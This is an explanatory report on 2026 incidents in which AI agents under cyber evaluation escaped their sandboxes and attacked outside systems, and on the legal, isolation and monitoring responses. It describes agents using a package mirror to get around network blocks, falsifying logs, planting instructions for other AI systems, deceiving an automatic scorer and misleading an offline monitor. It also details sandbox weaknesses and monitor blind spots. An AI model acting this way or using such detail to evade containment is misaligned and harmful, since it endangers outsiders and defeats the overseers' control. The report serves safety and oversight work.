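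OpenAI's public description of the attack may matter in later cases, because it would make it hard for the company to call a second attack of the same kind a surprise. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

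As IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI itself reported the 80 or more losses of control that the state cites, and nobody has confirmed them as separate cyberattacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations and held both named OpenAI companies liable for each, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably cost it far more.

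*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees two possible benefits in the lawsuit. A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of the attack. That account would be valuable because OpenAI limited what the outside researchers could examine, but a settlement before trial could prevent it from emerging.

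The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by responding to the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. By mid-November no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and partner

When an evaluation partner runs the test, a victim can try to sue the partner, the developer or both. A contract between the two companies can decide which of them ultimately bears the cost, but it cannot take away the victim's claim, because the victim never agreed to it. In California, if both companies negligently caused the loss, each can be liable for all of the victim's economic damages.

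Suppose an agent causes $500,000 of recoverable loss. The partner had promised the developer a closed network and agreed to cover the cost of any breach up to its fee of $200,000. The victim could collect the full $500,000 from the developer, which could then recover $200,000 from the partner and would have to pay the remaining $300,000 itself. Evaluation companies are usually much smaller than the developers they serve, so a low limit like this is likely, and the developer has good reason to do its own check of the network.

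It therefore matters whether the open connection at Irregular was a misconfiguration or a misunderstanding. If the contract required a closed network and Irregular set it up wrongly, Irregular broke the contract. If the contract did not mention internet access, each company could blame the other for not asking.

Contracts should also cover notification of intrusions. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation companies and sandbox platforms require notice of an incident that starts in a supplier's environment and reaches theirs. It also raises the case of a company that has no contract with the supplier. Every outsider in the 2026 intrusions was in that position, so contract terms could not help them. Lewis Silkin likewise recommends robust contracts and due diligence on suppliers, which would help a developer but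 not the owner of a small website that the developer's agent attacks by mistake.

### Duties to give notice

Under data protection law, the organisation that suffered the breach is mostly the one that must give notice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for personal data to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. A breach includes the loss or destruction of data as well as its theft, so Claude Opus 4.7's deletion of the account could count if the business comes under the GDPR.

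The 72-hour notification period does not start until the victim becomes aware of the intrusion. If only the developer has the records, any delay in telling the victim also delays the warning to the people whose data the agent read. A developer that keeps personal data in an agent's logs may acquire its own duties, though lawyers could dispute when. American negligence law offers a more general argument for notification, because someone who creates a danger, even innocently, may have to take reasonable care to prevent further harm once they discover it. Telling the owner about a stolen password is an obvious way to do so.

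Laws written for AI developers require them to report incidents to governments, but set a high threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report within 24 hours and may send the report to another suitable authority. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an unreleased model can qualify.

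Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and a break-in that only exposes data is not among them. The Hugging Face attack might fall under one category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some agents tried to falsify their logs, and ExploitGym is designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But under the law, a catastrophe is an event such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could argue that the attack revealed no greater risk of anything on that scale.

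The front page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint may still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base claims on breaches of other laws.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours after a developer determines that a safety incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the 2026 intrusions. Like SB 53, it is aimed at severe harm and requires notice to the state rather than to the owner of the hacked system.

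The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories to the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise a first report within five days when their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

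The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for a planned trial of an AI system, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The duty to report is therefore clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack.

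The United Kingdom has no equivalent. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed incident reporting, enforceable containment, and liability among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee also criticises the lack of any duty to report near misses. Such a duty would matter in a case like myNetwork, where a student stopped the attack before it harmed the project's users.

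### How long the owners waited

The table compares cases in which the timing is at least partly known. It includes two intrusions into Australian government systems.

| Case | Access | Developer's discovery | Notice to the owner | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | About 20 July | About a day or less |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | Late July | Within days of the start of its review | Days |
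| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI: New South Wales government | Not known | Not known | Within 48 hours, according to OpenAI | At most two days |

Irregular warned OpenAI on 29 July, and six days later OpenAI made a public statement about the website that its model had attacked. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to come to light. Prompt notice after discovery is therefore only a partial measure of good conduct, because a developer that does not check its records can discover an incident late and still give notice promptly.

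Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack itself. California's complaint says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report and Lewis Silkin's summary of OpenAI's first announcement say that OpenAI discovered the attack separately. Hugging Face had announced an incident on 16 July, which could have prompted OpenAI's search.

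Lowenstein Sandler writes that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves. This fits at least some of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents but not Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion and, as the law firm also reports, had already contacted the FBI. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, whereas the small businesses in the other cases might never have found out if the developer had not told them.

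### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the internal agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending, not to test security, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to obtain non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

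OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the site, at a public inbox for reporting security flaws. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

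The government caused some of that delay, but OpenAI had already waited four weeks, and then described the intrusion as a flaw to repair. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report based on the BBC's coverage, says he explained that staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and wanted to speak to technical staff on the other side. He admitted this was not enough, promised to notify victims in future even before OpenAI fully understood an incident, and supported a mandatory reporting law. He credited new monitoring for the faster notice to New South Wales.

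The case is relevant to security testing because here too the owner had consented to nothing, and only OpenAI had a full record of what the agent did. The agent had an ordinary research task, which weakens any argument that the danger comes only from telling agents to hack. A reporting law limited to cyber evaluations would not have covered the incident. If OpenAI had noticed the June intrusion when it happened, it would also have had a clear warning three weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face.

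Australia's federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had started no investigation or prosecution, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The police answer does not establish that the agent broke no law, since it does not address whether an offence took place.

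The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations without releasing the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The text, however, recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the text creates no duty and sets no start date.

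Officials will also consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that a developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent. The proposal resembles the offence that Mishcon de Reya raised for the UK, and the law would likewise need to define the required precautions clearly.

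The parliamentary committee has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the report calls for clear reporting deadlines and would stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. This is a sensible bargain, because the developer is often the only party that knows an intrusion took place and would otherwise have a strong reason not to look for one. The recommendations do not change the law, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

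### Investigations in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC has since sent both companies civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing material and statements about privacy. The FTC reportedly also plans to question their top executives. Like California, it may therefore compare what the companies promised with what they did. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

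Fifteen states have jointly demanded information from OpenAI and told it to preserve its records of the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI never released the research model to the public, which could matter in court because some duties begin only when a product reaches customers.

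By mid-November, at least eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those cases do not concern the hack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit, filed in June, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. A ruling on those claims could help to settle what care an AI developer owes the public, but people who use ChatGPT have chosen to deal with OpenAI, whereas the owner of a system that an agent attacks has not.

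## Isolating a test from live systems

If an agent cannot reach other people's systems, the tester does not have to rely on its restraint, which is difficult to predict. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 incidents. AISI now holds that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

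AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts: limits on the tools a model can use, barriers that stop it from taking over the machine it runs on (the host), and controls on its network contact with other systems. A test can be strong in one part and weak in another. In July, AISI's agents never broke out of their virtual machines, but they acted against strangers through an open internet connection.

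### Degrees of isolation

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Ordinary access to the host's other programs and files | Flaws in the kernel, which the container shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | Direct attacks on the host's kernel | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine; any network connection |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Connections from the test to outside systems | Permitted exceptions; flaws in the firewall |
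| List of approved destinations | Connections to everything not on the list | Harmful use of the listed sites |
| Cached copy of the internet | Contact with live sites, if the cache only serves saved pages | Flaws in the cache; live requests, if it passes them on |
| Separate hardware | Attacks through a machine shared with other work | Any network connection |
| Air gap | Every network route to the outside | People, removable media and updates |

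Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. An agent that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel can take over the host and everything else running on it. An ordinary container is therefore a poor barrier for a cyber evaluation. Some ExploitGym tasks test whether an agent can attack a kernel.

*Isolation Levels*, part of the guide to METR's evaluation system Hawk, describes an option between the two. A program called gVisor imitates a kernel and handles the agent's requests, so an attack written for the real kernel reaches the imitation instead. Hawk's stricter level uses either gVisor or a small virtual machine. Hawk does not start the test if it cannot apply one of the stricter level's controls. This is sensible, because people can easily overlook a missing control when a test appears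 to run normally.

Network controls need to be somewhere the agent cannot change them. An agent that has taken over a machine may be able to switch off a firewall running on it. A separate firewall outside that machine would still block the agent's traffic.

A list of approved destinations limits where an agent can go, but not what it does there. At its stricter level, Hawk accepts only exact site names and rejects patterns that would admit every address under a domain, which avoids approving sites that nobody has checked. But an exact list that included GitHub would not have stopped AISI's agent from sending a malicious code change to a project there. A tester who wants an agent to download software also has to block uploads, messages and new accounts.

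A cached copy can be safer if it holds only pages saved before the test and never contacts a live site. OpenAI's WebCache service was less restrictive. It gave some research workloads access to internet content under central controls, and OpenAI found that agents had used it to set up their May relay on Hugging Face. A true cached copy could not have passed on their requests. However, searches, logins and unsaved pages do not work in such a copy.

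Separate hardware keeps an agent away from other work that would otherwise share its machine, which is useful when the agent might break out of its virtual machine during a test. It does not restrict network access, so a dedicated machine with an open internet connection would not have prevented AISI's incident.

### What an air gap costs and what can cross it

An air gap removes every network connection, wired or wireless, between the test environment and other networks, so the model has to run inside the test environment. Most outside evaluators use a model through an application programming interface (API), which carries text to and from the developer's servers. A test that depends on this connection is not air-gapped, even if the tester filters the traffic carefully.

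For a true air gap, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the expensive chips that run it must both be on the isolated side. A developer can do this for its own tests, but an outside evaluator would need the developer to hand over the weights or provide a room and equipment. Developers have become more reluctant to share weights. Since the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic have described tighter controls on access to them, even for their own staff.

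An air gap also takes up staff time, because someone has to copy each software package and update, check it and carry it across. If a necessary file is missing, an agent may face an impossible task, which can make it more dangerous. On 8 May, for instance, an OpenAI agent that could not reach the files for its task tried and failed to force its way onto the internet. Testers who tighten the isolation should therefore check again that each task is solvable.

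Material still has to cross the air gap, and an attack can cross with it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. Investigators believe it got in on removable drives. In an agent test, a drive that brings in an update could also carry data or a malicious program out. A staff member might also copy a file to an office computer to examine it, or briefly connect a laptop to both networks.

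The test record also has to leave the isolated environment. It contains text and code written by the agent, and a reviewer may open it on a connected computer or give it to an AI grader. AISI's agent planted instructions for other AI systems in a bug report, and a test record could contain similar ones. Reviewers can reduce the risk by treating the record as untrusted, never running code from it on a connected machine, and keeping the AI grader off the internet.

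An air gap does not isolate the machines inside it from one another. If OpenAI's agents had shared a package service behind an air gap, they could not have reached Hugging Face, but they could still have used the service to exchange messages.

### Indirect network paths

The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited was a package mirror, a permitted go-between to the public registries. In outline, the connections were:

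- Sandbox → internet: blocked
- Sandbox → package mirror: allowed
- Package mirror → internet: allowed
- Sandbox → package mirror → internet: open if an agent can make the mirror send requests for it

The boundary of a test includes everything an agent can reach through permitted services. To find it, a tester can list every service that the sandbox may contact, then every system that those services may contact, and continue until the list stops growing. Suppose a sandbox can reach only a mirror and a log server. The mirror connects to outside systems, and the log server sends alerts through an email system that can send to any address.

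A log server that sends one fixed message to one address gives an agent much less opportunity to reach the internet than a package mirror that fetches whatever address it receives. But a flaw can remove these limits, so removing the onward connection is safer. A tester could fill the mirror with the necessary packages before the test and then disconnect it from the internet, so that an agent that took over the mirror could not get out through it.

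Some providers run web search or code execution on their own servers, which gives the model a less obvious way out of the sandbox. The sandbox's network rules do not apply to those servers, so METR advises testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting internet access. A request that includes an image's web address can have the same effect, because the provider's server may fetch the image. Operators of Hawk can block both at the stricter level. The resulting error message deliberately omits the name of the setting that would lift the restriction, since the model under test might read it.

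In one of Hawk's configurations, a container with no network setting of its own has no internet access unless the settings of another container in the same test allow it. METR warns that Hawk's usual guarantees do not automatically apply when the sandbox runs at an outside hosting provider, so testers have to verify the isolation there. Such a check would have helped Irregular's customers.

A better arrangement is to give the sandbox no outbound connection at all. In Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, the program that calls the model sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the agent can work without the sandbox having access to the model's API. The sandbox still has to return the results of those commands, and AISI notes that an agent might in future use them to attack the controlling program. This path is much narrower than an internet connection, but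 it is still a risk for testers to consider.

An isolated environment can also reveal information about the people running a test. In a separate experiment, AISI asked an agent called OpenClaw to explore an environment whose only external access was through internal proxies to language models. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out its operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Some clues came from domain names and security certificates. This information could help an agent attack its surroundings or deceive staff, so testers should remove names and records that the task does not need.

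### Layers that fail together

Any barrier can fail, so a tester needs several. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent in a virtual machine, blocks its traffic at the edge of that machine, and blocks it again at a firewall around the whole cluster. Suppose also that in 1% of runs, each layer would fail to stop an agent that tried to leave.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all three occur in the same run is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a shared fault also disables all three layers in 0.1% of runs, the combined failure rate rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in a thousand. The next table shows the effect over 100,000 runs, and what happens if the laboratory adds a fourth layer that also fails in 1% of runs.

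| Arrangement | Chance of complete failure per run | Expected failures in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Three layers with a shared fault | About 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
| Four layers, all disabled by the shared fault | About 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
| Four layers, one of them unaffected by the fault | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 |

The shared fault matters far more than the layers' separate weaknesses. A fourth layer adds almost no protection if the same fault disables it, but reduces the expected failures about a hundredfold if it is independent. A laboratory should therefore check what its layers have in common before adding another. For example, two firewalls may take their settings from the same faulty file or share an administrator's password.

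A permitted service can also be a shared weakness. If every firewall has an exception for the package mirror, an agent that takes over the mirror may pass through all of them. OpenAI's package service was such a weakness on 9 July, when an agent used it to get around a network block.

The same expected number of failures can carry different chances of an accident, because configuration errors usually affect a whole batch of runs. If the 100,000 runs came in 100 batches of 1,000, and the shared fault affected 0.1% of batches, the laboratory would still expect about 100 failures. But it would have a roughly 90% chance of seeing no faulty batch and a 10% chance of seeing at least one, in which all 1,000 runs were open. A long record without accidents would then be weak evidence that the layers were sound.

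The percentages are invented, and real agents look for weaknesses rather than testing barriers at random. Agents that can communicate may also share what they find, so one discovery can turn a rare failure into a common one. The example shows how strongly the result depends on independence, but it cannot be used to estimate the risk at any actual laboratory.

### What developers and AISI now require

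OpenAI designed its new rules on the assumption that an agent may use an unknown flaw to take over a machine or service. High-risk or untrusted code must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from opening a new route. High-risk workloads must not have direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for particular tasks. Other research needs case-by-case approval to fetch live pages through that service.

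OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can reach. This is the most important change for indirect paths, because the July agents got out through such a service. But sandboxes are also allowed to reach the cached service, and OpenAI does not describe in detail how it differs from WebCache. If the cached service can still contact live sites for other users, the separation between their requests and those from high-risk tests has to be very reliable.

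Anthropic concentrated on its evaluation partners. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment, and asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API.
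- Keep the API keys, which work like passwords, outside the sandbox. An agent with a key could otherwise make model requests of its own.
- Verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision. It should stop and report if it succeeds. This happens without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
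- Confirm that each challenge is solvable, and state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions to the agent.

Partners must also monitor runs as they happen. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt actions outside the scope. The practices cover cyber evaluations that partners run with their own software, sandboxes or agents. Anthropic says it also follows these practices internally.

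The escape test is useful only if it is long enough. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per run of finding a particular way out. It would have about an 18% chance of finding it at least once in 200 practice runs, but about a 99% chance in an evaluation of 5,000 runs. Anthropic therefore advises partners to test for escapes at length before an evaluation with many runs. The second sandbox is also important, because a model that escapes might not stop as instructed.

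Anthropic's review of its recent evaluations supports the rule about checking configurations. The review found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's internal sandboxes to reach external resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of them led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OpenAI adds that gaps can appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, so configurations need to be checked repeatedly.

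AISI leaves more to the judgement of technical leads and senior staff, who decide case by case. Its guidelines match the sandbox to the risk, from containers for simpler tests to strongly isolated virtual machines for high-risk ones. Since July, AISI has required staff to justify internet access instead of treating it as the default, and it is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges.

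| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose tests do the rules cover? | Its own research workloads | Its own and its partners' cyber evaluations | Its own evaluations |
| When may an agent use the internet? | High-risk work may use only a cached service | By exception, after a review of whether the testers can detect and halt violations | When staff can justify it |
| What protects the host? | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | A hardened sandbox of no specified type | Containers or virtual machines, according to risk |
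| How does it deal with supporting services? | It isolates, restricts or replaces them | It permits only the model's API | It is adding fine-grained network controls |
| How does it check the isolation? | Regular automated attacks, partly still in development | Verification before every evaluation, plus escape attempts | No fixed check announced; the guidelines tailor the sandbox to each test |

OpenAI has the most detailed measures against indirect paths, and Anthropic most clearly requires testers to check before a test. A careful tester would do both. AISI's flexible approach suits an institute that runs many kinds of test, but it relies on staff to reconsider old decisions when a more capable model arrives, and in July they did not do so soon enough. AISI could approve internet access only for a named model, so that the permission ends when the model changes.

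Each organisation wrote these rules for itself or its partners, and outsiders cannot easily verify that staff follow them. AISI's open-source tools may do more to spread common practice. The institute has helped METR, Apollo Research (which evaluates advanced AI models) and the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) adopt its sandboxes.

### Matching the isolation to the test

Taken together, the rules and the July failures suggest the following minimum for each kind of test:

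| Kind of test | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed range | Virtual machine | Two independent outbound blocks, with all packages installed beforehand |
| Deliberate attempt to escape a sandbox | Virtual machine inside a second sandbox, on separate hardware | No outside connection from either sandbox and no services shared with other work |
| Range with internet access for tools | Virtual machine | A saved copy of the tools; if that is impossible, approved downloads only |
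| Range combined with a consenting live target | Separate virtual machines for attacks on the range and on the live target | No outside access from the range; only the listed target addresses from the other machine |
| Consenting live target alone | Virtual machine | Only the listed target addresses |

Tests against a live system whose owner has not agreed, the last kind in the first section, are left out because isolation cannot make them authorised. An air gap would be justified mainly when a model's escape could cause severe harm and the task needs nothing from outside. It would be excessive for a simple puzzle given to a weak model, where a well-configured container may be enough.

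Live targets need a further precaution because an agent that takes control of a server may be able to reach whatever that server can. In the invented test of Ostrel Parcels, a firewall could confine the agent to the booking site's two listed addresses, but the booking site might itself have a connection to the payroll system. Ostrel would therefore have to restrict its own server's connections during the test. On the shared cloud machine, a firewall that checks only addresses also cannot separate Ostrel's site from a neighbour's at the same address. A filter that also checks the site's name would help, but it could not stop an agent that had already taken over the whole machine.

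### Cost, realism and outside evaluators

Strong isolation is expensive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's pause in training and its security and alignment work caused significant costs and delays in its most advanced research. Some workloads were resuming slowly in late August, and others needed further upgrades. OpenAI does not report the cost of the new sandboxes separately.

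METR reports that in one of Hawk's tightly controlled virtual machines, a task that started programs one after another managed about 35 a second, compared with about 410 under a more open setting, because Hawk records each program before letting it start. The difference disappeared with 64 such tasks running at once, so the slowdown depends heavily on the kind of work. Some browsers and older 32-bit programs do not run in certain hardened sandboxes, and none of the hardened options supports the graphics chips (GPUs) that many AI tasks need. A tester can allow a GPU at the stricter level, but that part of the test then runs in an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using dedicated machines.

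Isolation can also make a test less realistic, since human attackers can use the internet and an agent without it may look less capable than it is. This matters less when the agent needs only known tools or documents, because the tester can save them in advance. If the agent has to publish or send something, the test range needs a simulated version of the outside service. AISI says it wants its new network controls to preserve enough realism, but it has not shown how much they change the results.

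The rules may be hardest for independent evaluators to follow, because they have smaller budgets and less control over the models. According to AISI, Apollo Research replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect offered secure sandboxes and other features "which would take us months to build ourselves". Shared tools make the work more manageable, but a small team still needs people who can configure and check them.

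A developer could instead host the sandbox for outside evaluators. This would save the evaluators money and could allow air-gapped tests without the weights leaving the developer's premises. But the evaluators would depend on the company they were assessing for the test environment and its records, so they would need the right to inspect the configuration and keep a complete copy of the results. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) sets out a matrix of access and risk in a paper on secure third-party access to advanced AI models. Grading access this way could spare evaluators the strictest conditions when they ask only for a model that keeps its normal safeguards. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction, because its new practices do not apply to customers who use its safeguarded models.

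## Monitoring a test and stopping it

Isolation can fail without anyone knowing, as it did in Irregular's tests, so testers also need a way to notice when an agent leaves its scope. The person or program that notices must have the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's staff received a clear warning two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but let the test continue.

### Who noticed first

| Test | First known action outside the scope | Testers' first sign | When the runs ended | Who noticed first |
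|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 May | Late May | OpenAI began stopping them on 19 July | An OpenAI team saw the early signs; Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23 July | Before anyone noticed | PyPI's security systems caught the malicious package; Anthropic found the rest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Before anyone noticed | Anthropic |
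| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert on 28 July | Probably Demir, the student who tested the code |

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

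A second alarm, on 5 July, led to the repair of the package service, but incident-response leaders still did not see why the message board mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced its incident, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

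The alarm that finally ended the test came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until 17.37. In between, agents read the 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of the machine running the package service.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing. US congressman Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

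AISI responded fastest. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team was reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But its agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. The timeline that Willison reproduces shows the agent still trying to cover its tracks after Demir's public warning, so Demir probably noticed before AISI did.

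### What each kind of monitor can see

Network monitoring records which outside systems a test contacts and how much data it sends. In a sealed range, any connection to the internet is a reason for alarm. Anthropic believed that Irregular's exercises were sealed, so a check of the network logs would probably have exposed the open connection. Casar asked whether anyone had collected those logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, and complained that Anthropic had not answered.

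Network monitoring is weaker when the agent is allowed to go online. AISI's agents could visit GitHub, so the attack on myNetwork did not trigger an alert until the agent used Tor. Traffic through a permitted service, such as OpenAI's package mirror, can also look like ordinary software downloads.

Host monitoring looks for suspicious activity on the machines, such as a new administrator account. OpenAI's staff learned from this kind of evidence on 5 July that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI is now adding sensors to its machines and tripwires, which are decoys that legitimate programs have no reason to touch. An agent may also attack the monitor. The keys that agents read on 19 July included some for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Alarms and records should therefore go to a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

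A monitor can also check each tool call (a command or other action that the agent asks its software to carry out) and block it before it takes effect. In a cyber evaluation, a permitted command and a forbidden one may differ only in their target, so Anthropic requires its evaluation partners to give their monitor the scope of the exercise.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the automatic scorer. However, the reasoning can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. Before the attack, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

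### Testing the monitors on past incidents

Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its first three incidents. The table gives the share of each agent's turns or actions that a monitor would have flagged or blocked, according to Anthropic's own results.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from public models | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
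| Auto mode, which checks actions in the coding tool Claude Code | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads the record afterwards | About 50% during the attack | About 1% | Flagged, but no rate given |

The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three agents, since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they also flagged many turns from before the agents reached the internet, because they detect hacking in general and the test requires hacking. Anthropic leaves both the classifiers and auto mode off in cyber evaluations because they flag so much.

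Auto mode blocks one action at a time and lets the agent try another, but after three blocks in a row it asks the user what to do. If blocks were independent, three in a row would take about seven actions on average at Mythos 5's block rate, and more than 3,000 at the research model's. Real blocks tend to cluster, so these figures are illustrative. Anthropic says that auto mode might not have prevented harm by the research model.

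The offline monitor missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the commands and their results, without the model's reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, because the monitor caught the research model only after that model had written about the harm it was doing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both models.

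After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor to detect agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents but does not publish detection rates. Because Anthropic designed the monitor with these incidents in mind, the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of escape.

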